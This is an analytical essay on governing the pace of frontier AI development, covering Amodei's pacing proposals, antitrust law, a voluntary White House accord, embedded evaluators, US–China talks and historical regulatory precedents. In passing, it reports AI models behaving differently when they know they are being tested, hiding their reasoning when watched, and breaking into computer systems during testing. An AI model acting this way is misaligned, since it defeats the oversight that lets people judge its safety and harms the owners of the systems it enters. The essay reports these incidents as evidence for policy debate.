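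Both kinds of dependence have drawn criticism. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. METR takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. None of this shows that either evaluator has softened a finding. A government could remove much of the doubt by choosing the evaluators and charging the companies a fee to fund them, much as large developers will fund New York's new AI office.

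OpenAI's terms show what employee-like access has meant in practice. On 16 November it signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* calls the assessors good choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

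These terms are better than secrecy, but they give evaluators no power to stop anything. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that when outsiders tested OpenAI's Astra before its release, the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

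### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Amodei's second step could break American competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats some joint research more leniently, but the firm's lawyers think it would protect the companies only partly.

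Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Whatever its merits, the suit gives executives a reason to say less in public about what would make them slow down, although rivals need that information to respond.

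The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies fear that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

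Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop models could easily start discussing prices or customers. But companies can also slow down without a waiver. Any company can do so on its own, and competitors can jointly lobby for a law that slows them all, since American courts generally protect petitions to the government. If Congress set the limit, the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

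### When checking is enough

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. That may be too pessimistic. Suppose two equally matched companies value the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 4 |

The company's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. If it thinks the rival will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Here the obstacle is mistrust, and evaluators who could confirm that the rival had slowed might be enough to remove it.

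If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market, the company does better by racing whether its rival races or slows. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Perfect information about the rival would not change this, but a penalty of 5 for racing would make slowing the better choice in both cases.

Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between companies. Amodei's plan starts with evaluators, which makes most sense if mistrust is the main obstacle. If the gain from winning is large enough, as Trump evidently believes, the plan also needs a law with penalties.

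### The accord's four layers

The document that Trump and the company leaders signed is a single page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
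2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

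The first layer responds directly to the summer's break-ins. It covers models during training, and some of the models involved in the break-ins were still in development. But the accord has no penalties or deadlines and puts no public authority in charge. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify how to test models. When reporters asked Trump whether it was binding, he answered, "I think it's morally binding" (CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). The four layers also don't limit the speed of development, so a company could comply in full while accelerating.

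Seven companies had made a similar promise to President Biden in July 2023, and nine more joined later.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, later 16 | Six |
| Models covered | New models more powerful than any then released | Frontier models, including during training |
| Outside scrutiny | Experts test models before release | An auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls |
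| Publication | Reports on models' abilities, limits and risks | Not among the four layers |
| Role of the board | Not specified | An independent committee oversees the controls |
| Penalties | None | None |

Companies have a mixed record on their 2023 commitments. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their promises. The average was a little over 50%, although OpenAI scored 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Outsiders could not tell whether those companies had poor security or had good security that they did not describe.

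The 2026 accord partly addresses that weakness by requiring an outside assessor, but the company chooses the assessor and need not publish the findings. The 2023 commitments at least called for public reports. Within about three months of those commitments, Biden also issued an order requiring some of the same information by law, but Trump's accord came with no such order.

### Would slowing down in 2023 have helped?

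In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to humanity, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but no leading company paused. The letter's organiser, Max Tegmark, blamed a "race to the bottom" (The Guardian, 2023).

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of that year could hardly act as agents or sustain a deception. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, so he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

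This is plausible as a claim about experiments. Researchers could not have studied how hundreds of agents work together to break out of a test until such agents existed. Companies also revised their early safety frameworks partly because they had guessed wrong about what to measure.

The weakness in Amodei's argument is that governments needed time as well as laboratories. He asked what to do with the pause, but the 2023 signatories had wanted independent experts to audit shared safety protocols, and governments to create AI regulators, track large computing facilities and build a system of auditing and certification. None of this work required a model that could hack. More than three years later, *Pacing the Frontier* stated that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI deliberately.

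A pause is more useful to researchers when they have better models to study, but a legislature takes about as long to pass a bill whatever the models can do. If a six-month pause in 2023 had delayed all later progress by six months, the break-ins of July 2026 would have happened in January 2027, the month New York's and Illinois's safety laws take effect. This example probably overstates the benefit of a pause. Companies would have kept buying chips and developing ideas, so they could have partly caught up afterwards, and legislators might have used the extra time to put off acting.

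Governments could also have prepared without any slowdown. Amodei partly accepts this in his June 2026 essay. He writes that safety advocates concentrated on preserving options, through measures such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, because most policymakers would not accept more, and he admits that those measures are not enough. His timing claim therefore justifies not pausing research in 2023 but does not excuse the failure to build regulators and methods of verification. The distinction between slowing down and preparing to do so still applies. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, are unsure whether slowing down will prove necessary but recommend preparing for it immediately with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

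### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, carry out tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement, and the last principle is to pace AI development as a whole. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the law (Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

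The newest idea is a speed limit, under which a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

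Suppose a company takes 120 days to build a new model, and each model helps it build the next in half the time. The tenth model would be ready after 120 + 60 + 30 + … days, or about 240 days. A waiting period after each model would add nine delays before the tenth.

| Waiting period | Time until the tenth model | Most new generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 days | No limit |
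| 14 days | 366 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 780 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 1,050 days | 4 |

The 60-day wait has the greatest effect when AI is greatly speeding up research. If people still needed a year to build each model, the wait would delay them only modestly, and they could keep working with older models in the meantime. The rule would therefore do little harm if fears of runaway progress proved unfounded, which makes it a good example of the reversible early steps that Bengio and others favour.

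The wait between generations limits how often new ones can appear, but not how much more capable each one may be. Somebody would also have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all (Schneider, Lambert and Sun, in *ModelTalk*). Embedded evaluators could help, because they could see which models a company was using for research.

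Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that the first two would force much change. The major companies already test their models and write risk reports, and a company could satisfy the letter of such a law by writing a reassuring report. He wants Amodei to explain who would judge whether a report was good enough.

### Those who would stop and those who would race

Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, rather than slow the companies building it. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with three co-authors, proposes measures intended to prevent anyone from building it for 20 years. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build superintelligence first, AI could do a great deal of good, and he believes careful companies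 can build it safely.

Their main disagreement is over whether careful engineering can make superintelligence safe. If it can, a 20-year ban would delay cures for many diseases and might save nobody, but otherwise pacing only postpones the disaster. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no reasons for his optimism, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause if every country took part. A ban would also be hard to enforce directly, because nobody can observe superintelligence before someone builds it. Inspectors would have to limit something else, such as computing power or automated AI research, and would need many of the same tools as a pacing agreement.

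Others refuse to slow down at all because of China. Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. In the two-company example, they are claiming that the prize for being the only one to race is enormous.

The size of the American lead limits how long the United States could delay AI development alone. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and the "extra year or two" that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk would use up all of it. He therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports and on the copying of American models, to widen the lead over the next three to five years and leave more room for negotiation.

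Sacks makes a different argument against new rules. He says Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without anyone's permission, and that the prospect of lawsuits already gives companies a reason to prevent misbehaviour. Yet the companies whose computers the models attacked were not the developers' customers, so they could not protect themselves by choosing a safer product. They could sue only after the attacks had harmed them.

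Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting companies design their own supervision. He notes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's share offering. Karpf would rather have the Federal Trade Commission, an existing consumer protection agency, enforce the law more aggressively. Amodei himself now writes that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

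### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Amodei wants talks with China to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, then move to testing before release. A mutual speed limit on self-improvement would come later, and a full pause last, if at all. He models the speed limit on SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. Aditya Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside much like one answering questions about recipes. Sinha adds that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them.

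China has little reason to welcome the plan as it stands. The state-owned Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The plan would ask China to accept limits after the United States has widened its lead, and the Soviet Union rejected a similar sequence in the Baruch Plan.

The United States and China have taken one small practical step, a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which the White House announced in a fact sheet after Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026. The channel could help one government persuade the other that a runaway AI agent was an accident and not an attack, but it does not limit what either may build. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, two months before they signed the nuclear test ban, so a modest arrangement can precede a larger one.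 The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance.

The results of the leaders' talks in Shenzhen in November are less certain. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but did not say what these would be. The Chinese account included a general statement that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. An earlier agreement was narrower but firmer, with the White House stating in writing in November 2024 that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

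### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models, except for safety work. This wait is a voluntary version of the speed limit Amodei wants Congress to impose, but at most about a quarter as long. The company has also postponed the internal use of one advanced model, moved some staff to safety and security, and plans to move another 100 (Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*).

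These measures are a real burden, but as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The company has since paused further general releases of frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks, so even a complete six-week stop would be brief.

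OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August, before Amodei's first essay, and has since let in its four assessors. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic says it will extend its own delay if it is not satisfied by January, but the accord does not oblige its competitors to wait.

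## What the cases share and where they differ

Only six companies signed the White House accord, and they had recent evidence that AI models could break into other people's computers, but nobody gained the power to make them slow down. The ozone treaty of 1987 also had to restrain a small group of companies. Its limits held, even though governments signed it before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone loss. Comparing the three older technologies with the five attempts to govern AI helps explain why the outcomes differed.

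| Case | Known when rules were set | Who had to comply | Who could revise, and how | How long revision took | Who bore the early cost | Powers that existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | What the bomb could do | Two rival powers in 1946; 191 treaty members now | A majority of treaty members, including all five nuclear powers and every member on the IAEA's board | Text never amended; tighter inspections six years after Iraq's secret programme came to light | States giving up weapons or secrecy | 1946: none. Treaty: see and decide, with weak enforcement and revision |
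| Recombinant DNA | Possible hazards, no recorded harm | A few laboratories, later thousands | NIH director, after public notice and a committee vote | 30 months at first, then about every three months | Researchers | All four over NIH-funded work, few over companies |
| Ozone | How CFCs could destroy ozone, but not how much | A few producers, through their governments | Members, after expert reports | 33 months to the first tightening | Chemical makers and their customers | All four for listed chemicals |
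| EU AI Act | Harms from particular uses; frontier risks only in outline | A handful of frontier developers, many other firms | Commission for details, legislators for the rest | Eight months for the Omnibus | AI developers and business users | All four in law; no fines on model developers yet |
| US law | Plausible catastrophes, few incidents | A few large developers | Presidents by order; state legislatures | 18 days for the export letter, under 15 months for Biden's order | Large developers | California: see and enforce in part. Federal: mostly voluntary |
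| Company frameworks | Dangerous abilities that companies could not test for reliably | Each company that wrote one | The company's own leaders | 13 months to Anthropic's first major change | The company that keeps its promise | See, decide and revise, all in-house |
| Company control | That profit might conflict with safety | OpenAI and Anthropic | Boards and owners; at OpenAI also two attorneys general | Five days to reverse Altman's dismissal | Investors and staff with shares | See and decide; enforcement failed once and is otherwise untested |
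| 2026 accord | Break-ins during tests; runaway progress only a forecast | Six companies | The companies, at regular meetings | No revision yet | Any company that slows down | See, through assessors the companies choose |

Having few actors made control easier to organise but did not produce it. In 1946 only two governments really mattered, and they could not agree. All four powers worked together only over NIH-funded laboratories and the listed ozone chemicals, and in both cases someone other than the regulated party made the final decision.

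The AI Act comes closest among the AI cases. According to Mondaq, a developer can be fined for giving the Commission misleading information, which strengthens the Commission's ability to find out what developers are doing. But the people a rule burdens usually also know the most about the technology, as chemists at DuPont did and engineers at OpenAI do now.

### Knowledge and control as separate conditions

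Collingridge described knowledge as growing over time while control shrinks. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson treats them as two conditions that vary from case to case. Knowledge means understanding what the risks are, which activities cause them and how. Control combines technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. If one condition is weak, the other can sometimes make up for it.

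Parson finds that industrial democracies have managed three kinds of risk fairly well. Some new technologies do harm in familiar ways, such as by releasing a known pollutant. People who want controls tend to lose the early arguments and win later, as the damage grows and cleaner methods improve. This works only if the environment can withstand the delay.

Governance has also succeeded with complex systems that rarely fail but could fail disastrously, such as civil nuclear power and aviation. Engineers can't calculate the risks precisely, so they build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone in politics objects. Parson cites estimates that Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and will cause some 4,000 early cancer deaths. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

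Parson also includes risky scientific research among his cases, with recombinant DNA as an example. Experts could barely estimate the danger, but funders could stop the work or set conditions, and the researchers were a small group who knew one another. He concedes that luck may explain the good outcome.

Control has been slower when scientists discovered a new way that something already in wide use causes harm, as with CFCs, and when the harm depends mostly on people's behaviour, as with smartphones and driving. Parson puts AI in another difficult group, technologies that nobody can define well. A single name covers many activities with different risks, so a rule may restrict harmless work, miss dangerous work or be easy to evade. Some of these groups overlap, and he does not offer them as a strict classification.

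Recombinant DNA and CFCs fall on opposite sides of this division, although both came under control. Scientists published warnings about both in 1974. NIH issued its guidelines two years later, while governments took 13 years to sign the ozone treaty.

Atomic weapons fit none of the groups well. The success Parson cites is civil nuclear power, and he lists the diversion of nuclear material to weapons among the most serious unresolved risks. In 1946 the technology was well understood and young enough to redirect. But Parson counts legal authority and political support as part of control, and nobody had either in both the United States and the Soviet Union.

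The five AI cases concern the same poorly defined technology but are meant to strengthen different conditions. State disclosure laws and the White House accord mainly add knowledge. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are attempts to add control. Company frameworks link knowledge to control, because a test result is supposed to trigger a safeguard, but the company can change that rule. The AI Act puts a similar link into law.

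### Where AI falls

AI has features of all three difficult groups. It is hard to define, and much of its harm comes from what users choose to do with it. The break-ins of 2026 also involved an unfamiliar mechanism, in which software carrying out its task entered systems that nobody had meant it to enter. Parson expects new mechanisms of harm to cause more delay than new technologies themselves. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues for treating malicious use, malfunctions and harms to society as a whole separately, because they arise in different ways.

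Training a frontier model is a much narrower activity and is easier to control. Only a few technically competent companies do it, in very large data centres. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that these companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI therefore wants European regulators to concentrate on the few leading developers instead of waiting for a major incident (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

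Frontier AI training still lacks two advantages that nuclear power has. Reactor operators run similar equipment for decades and learn from small failures, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Strict reactor safety also has broad political support, while the American president has called fear of AI a hoax.

AI development may also not stay concentrated among a few large developers. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, it will fall about 23-fold in three years, and many more organisations will be able to train a model as capable as today's best. Rules for a few large developers can delay the spread of a capability, but they can't prevent it permanently. This is one reason not to rely on training compute alone to decide which developers to regulate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) criticised that practice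 more strongly in its final version than in its draft.

Uncertainty also tends to favour whoever profits from going ahead. Parson cites the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that fisheries are overexploited because political pressure pushes officials towards optimistic estimates of how large a catch the stock can sustain. An AI company that interprets its own tests faces the same temptation. Anthropic's early policy guarded against it by treating an unclear result as dangerous, but the company later dropped the requirement to pause unilaterally, which such a result could have triggered.

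Parson proposes accepting stricter controls on weaker evidence, provided that regulators can later tighten, loosen or redirect them. He would give technical bodies more authority to make these changes, and admits that this would take some power from elected legislators.

### Rules designed to learn

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American rules that already followed what they call "planned adaptation". This requires an advance commitment to reconsider a rule from scratch and an organised effort to produce new evidence for that review.

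The researchers examined 32 federal initiatives, most of them concerned with health, safety or the environment, and found that only five met the definition. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that an agency had carried out the initiative, or because it involved no substantive change. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other programmes produced new knowledge but did not act on it. The highway safety agency, for example, published studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result.

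The five covered air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Five out of 32 is not a success rate for American regulation, because McCray and colleagues found many of their examples by asking officials and lawyers for suggestions, but five is still a small number given how hard they searched.

Air pollution regulation is the most useful example for AI. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main air standards every five years. The EPA at first limited the total quantity of particles in the air. As studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. The reviews changed what the rule measured as well as how strict it was. AI law may similarly need to switch from measuring training compute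 to measuring what a model can do. However, the EPA often missed its deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued.

McCray and colleagues found that outsiders had imposed planned adaptation on the agencies, and that all five programmes kept the people who assessed the evidence separate from those who changed the rule. After cargo doors failed on some DC-10 aircraft, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the department that regulates aviation. The authorities have adopted more than 80% of the board's recommendations. The board investigates near misses as well as crashes, whereas the state AI laws generally don't require companies to report near misses.

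McCray and colleagues mention the ozone treaty as an international example. NIH also gathered evidence and revised its rules, although it funded the research, studied its risks and made the final decision itself. The EU has started gathering evidence. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Office presented a survey of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum. The Commission has apparently not yet used such evidence to change the compute threshold. AI companies put testing and rule-making under the same leadership, an arrangement the five American programmes avoided.

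### Whether reviews happen

Review clauses are common, but governments often honour them late or not at all. British departments must generally review a significant regulation within five years. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an official watchdog, reported that fewer than 40% of regulations get their review by the deadline (*Defra improves performance on Post Implementation Reviews, but other departments lag behind*, 2025). Pressure can help. After public criticism and a minister's promise to Parliament, the environment department published 64 reviews in just over two years. But by May 2026, improvement across government had stopped, according to the committee's chair (Gibson, *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews*, 2026).

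A completed review may also achieve nothing. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *From review to reform* (2026) describes many cases in which reviewers had good evidence that a rule needed changing, but nobody acted on it.

The EU has a better system for reviewing laws than most of its members, but it is slow. In *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, the European Court of Auditors found review clauses in 32 of 34 recent laws. Yet 69 of 85 reviews due between 2013 and 2016 were late, and the average delay across the sample was just over a year. A November 2013 review warned that the official test for vehicle emissions might not reflect real driving, but the Commission ignored the warning when it prepared a new proposal on vehicle emissions two months later. In 2015 the Dieselgate scandal broke, over cars that polluted far more on the road than in tests.

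These delays would matter more with AI. If the AI Act's 2029 review came a year late, the length of tasks AI can do would grow about tenfold during the delay, assuming METR's latest doubling time holds. The Commission's guidance recommends collecting at least three full years of data before a thorough evaluation, and at the same rate the length would grow about 1,000-fold in that time.

Many reviews do not follow a schedule. The OECD's *Keeping rules fit for purpose through evaluation and review* (2025) found that only about a quarter of EU countries systematically require evaluations of all or major regulations. Ad hoc political decisions were the most common trigger. The Digital Omnibus fits this pattern, since legislators reopened the AI Act well before its first full review.

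*Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), by Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener in The Regulatory Review, counts at least 40 American statutes that call for repeated reviews. Agencies were more likely to conduct these reviews when the law set a clear deadline, such as "every five years", than when it used the word "periodically". But Congress rarely explained why it had chosen a particular interval.

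A simple model shows how to choose one. Suppose each review costs *c*, and the yearly damage from an outdated rule grows by *a* every year until the next review. With reviews every *T* years, the average yearly cost is

*c*/*T* + *aT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*a*). If four years is the right interval for one technology, a technology that makes rules outdated 16 times as fast needs a review every year. Bennear and Wiener suggest increasing the frequency in direct proportion to the rate of change, which would mean a review every three months. Damage that grows exponentially could justify intervals that short, and Xavier recommends reviews every three or six months for public bodies that use AI.

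Bennear and Wiener warn in a draft report for ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, that companies may resist a rule if they hope the next review will relax it. But the prospect of a review can also persuade opponents to accept a rule they would refuse if it were permanent. The ozone treaty probably benefited from this, because governments that disagreed about the science in 1987 could agree to a modest cut and review it later.

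### Timing, direction and money

Early action does not separate the successes from the failures. The Baruch Plan and the NIH guidelines both came early, but only the guidelines worked. The non-proliferation treaty and the ozone treaty achieved a good deal despite coming late.

When governments imposed control late, they made concessions to those who already depended on the technology. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons. Developing countries got extra time and money to give up CFCs. The AI Act exempts many high-risk systems already on sale when its obligations take effect. Such concessions can make control possible, but an open-ended exemption may leave the worst products in use.

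Whether a revision tightens or loosens the rules is a poor guide to its quality. NIH loosened its rules and the ozone treaty's members tightened theirs, both after experts had published or debated new evidence. The Digital Omnibus postponed some duties and added two bans. Biden's reporting order ended because a new president took office. In both biology and AI, regulated groups wanted most of the loosening, but NIH had to debate each proposal in public first, whereas AI companies don't have to debate changes to their safety frameworks in public.

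It also matters whether a rule stays in force when people can't agree to change it. If the ozone treaty's members had deadlocked over cancelling their 50% cut, the cut would have stayed in force. Likewise, European legislators had to pass a new law to delay the high-risk duties. A company can usually change its own framework without any outside body's agreement.

Companies obstructed controls on CFCs until producers expected regulation anyway and had substitutes to sell. Biotechnology companies mostly accepted NIH's voluntary scheme, when NIH was already relaxing its requirements in response to evidence. AI developers have no harmless substitute for a frontier model, and a developer that delays a release for safety loses sales unless its rivals have to wait too. Companies can therefore sincerely want a common rule, because it would protect careful developers from careless competitors, and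 still lobby to weaken its terms.

### Other explanations

The technology may matter more than the design of the rules. For example, the ozone treaty's members could limit nitrous oxide too, but they never have. A well-designed procedure was not enough, because there were millions of farms to regulate and no substitute for nitrogen. The procedure still mattered for CFCs, since it let governments move from a 50% cut to a phase-out without waiting for every parliament to approve it.

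A crisis makes action more likely, but it does not ensure that rivals will agree on what to do. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, and points to the world wars and the founding of the League of Nations and the United Nations. He allows that swift action is sometimes possible, as with the ozone treaty. Crises helped in several cases. The discovery of Iraq's weapons programme led to tighter inspections, and the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to strengthen its monitoring. But the Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima, and biologists restricted their own work before anyone was hurt.

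Rivalry explains the failure of 1946 better than timing does, and it also makes it harder for the United States and China to agree on AI. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union later supported the non-proliferation treaty while still rivals, because it mostly restrained other countries. This suggests that Washington and Beijing could more easily agree to keep dangerous AI from terrorists than to limit their own frontier models.

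Recombinant DNA may have been safe regardless of the guidelines. If so, its clean record is weak evidence that they would have contained a real danger. NIH's procedure for revising them is better evidence, since NIH used it to respond to new findings within a couple of years.

### How much eight cases can support

Eight cases are too few to show which feature made the difference. If six features could each be present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and eight cases cover at most eight of them. The three older technologies are also unrepresentative because they are famous. The cases leave out technologies that nobody tried to govern and small ones that governments handled with little trouble.

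Even complete agreement among the eight cases would prove little. If a pattern failed 31% of the time, the chance that eight cases drawn at random would all fit it would still be about 5% (0.69⁸), so a failure rate of almost a third would be hard to rule out. The five AI cases also share the same few years, much of the same politics and many of the same companies, with Anthropic appearing in all five. If they count as one case, there are only four in total, and a pattern that fitted all four could still fail about 53% of the time (0.47⁴ is also about 5%).

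The AI cases are also unfinished. California's first official advice on updating its law is due in January 2027, the AI Act's postponed duties begin that December, and Illinois's audits start in 2028. Someone judging the ozone treaty 18 months after governments signed it would have found that none of its limits on CFCs had taken effect.
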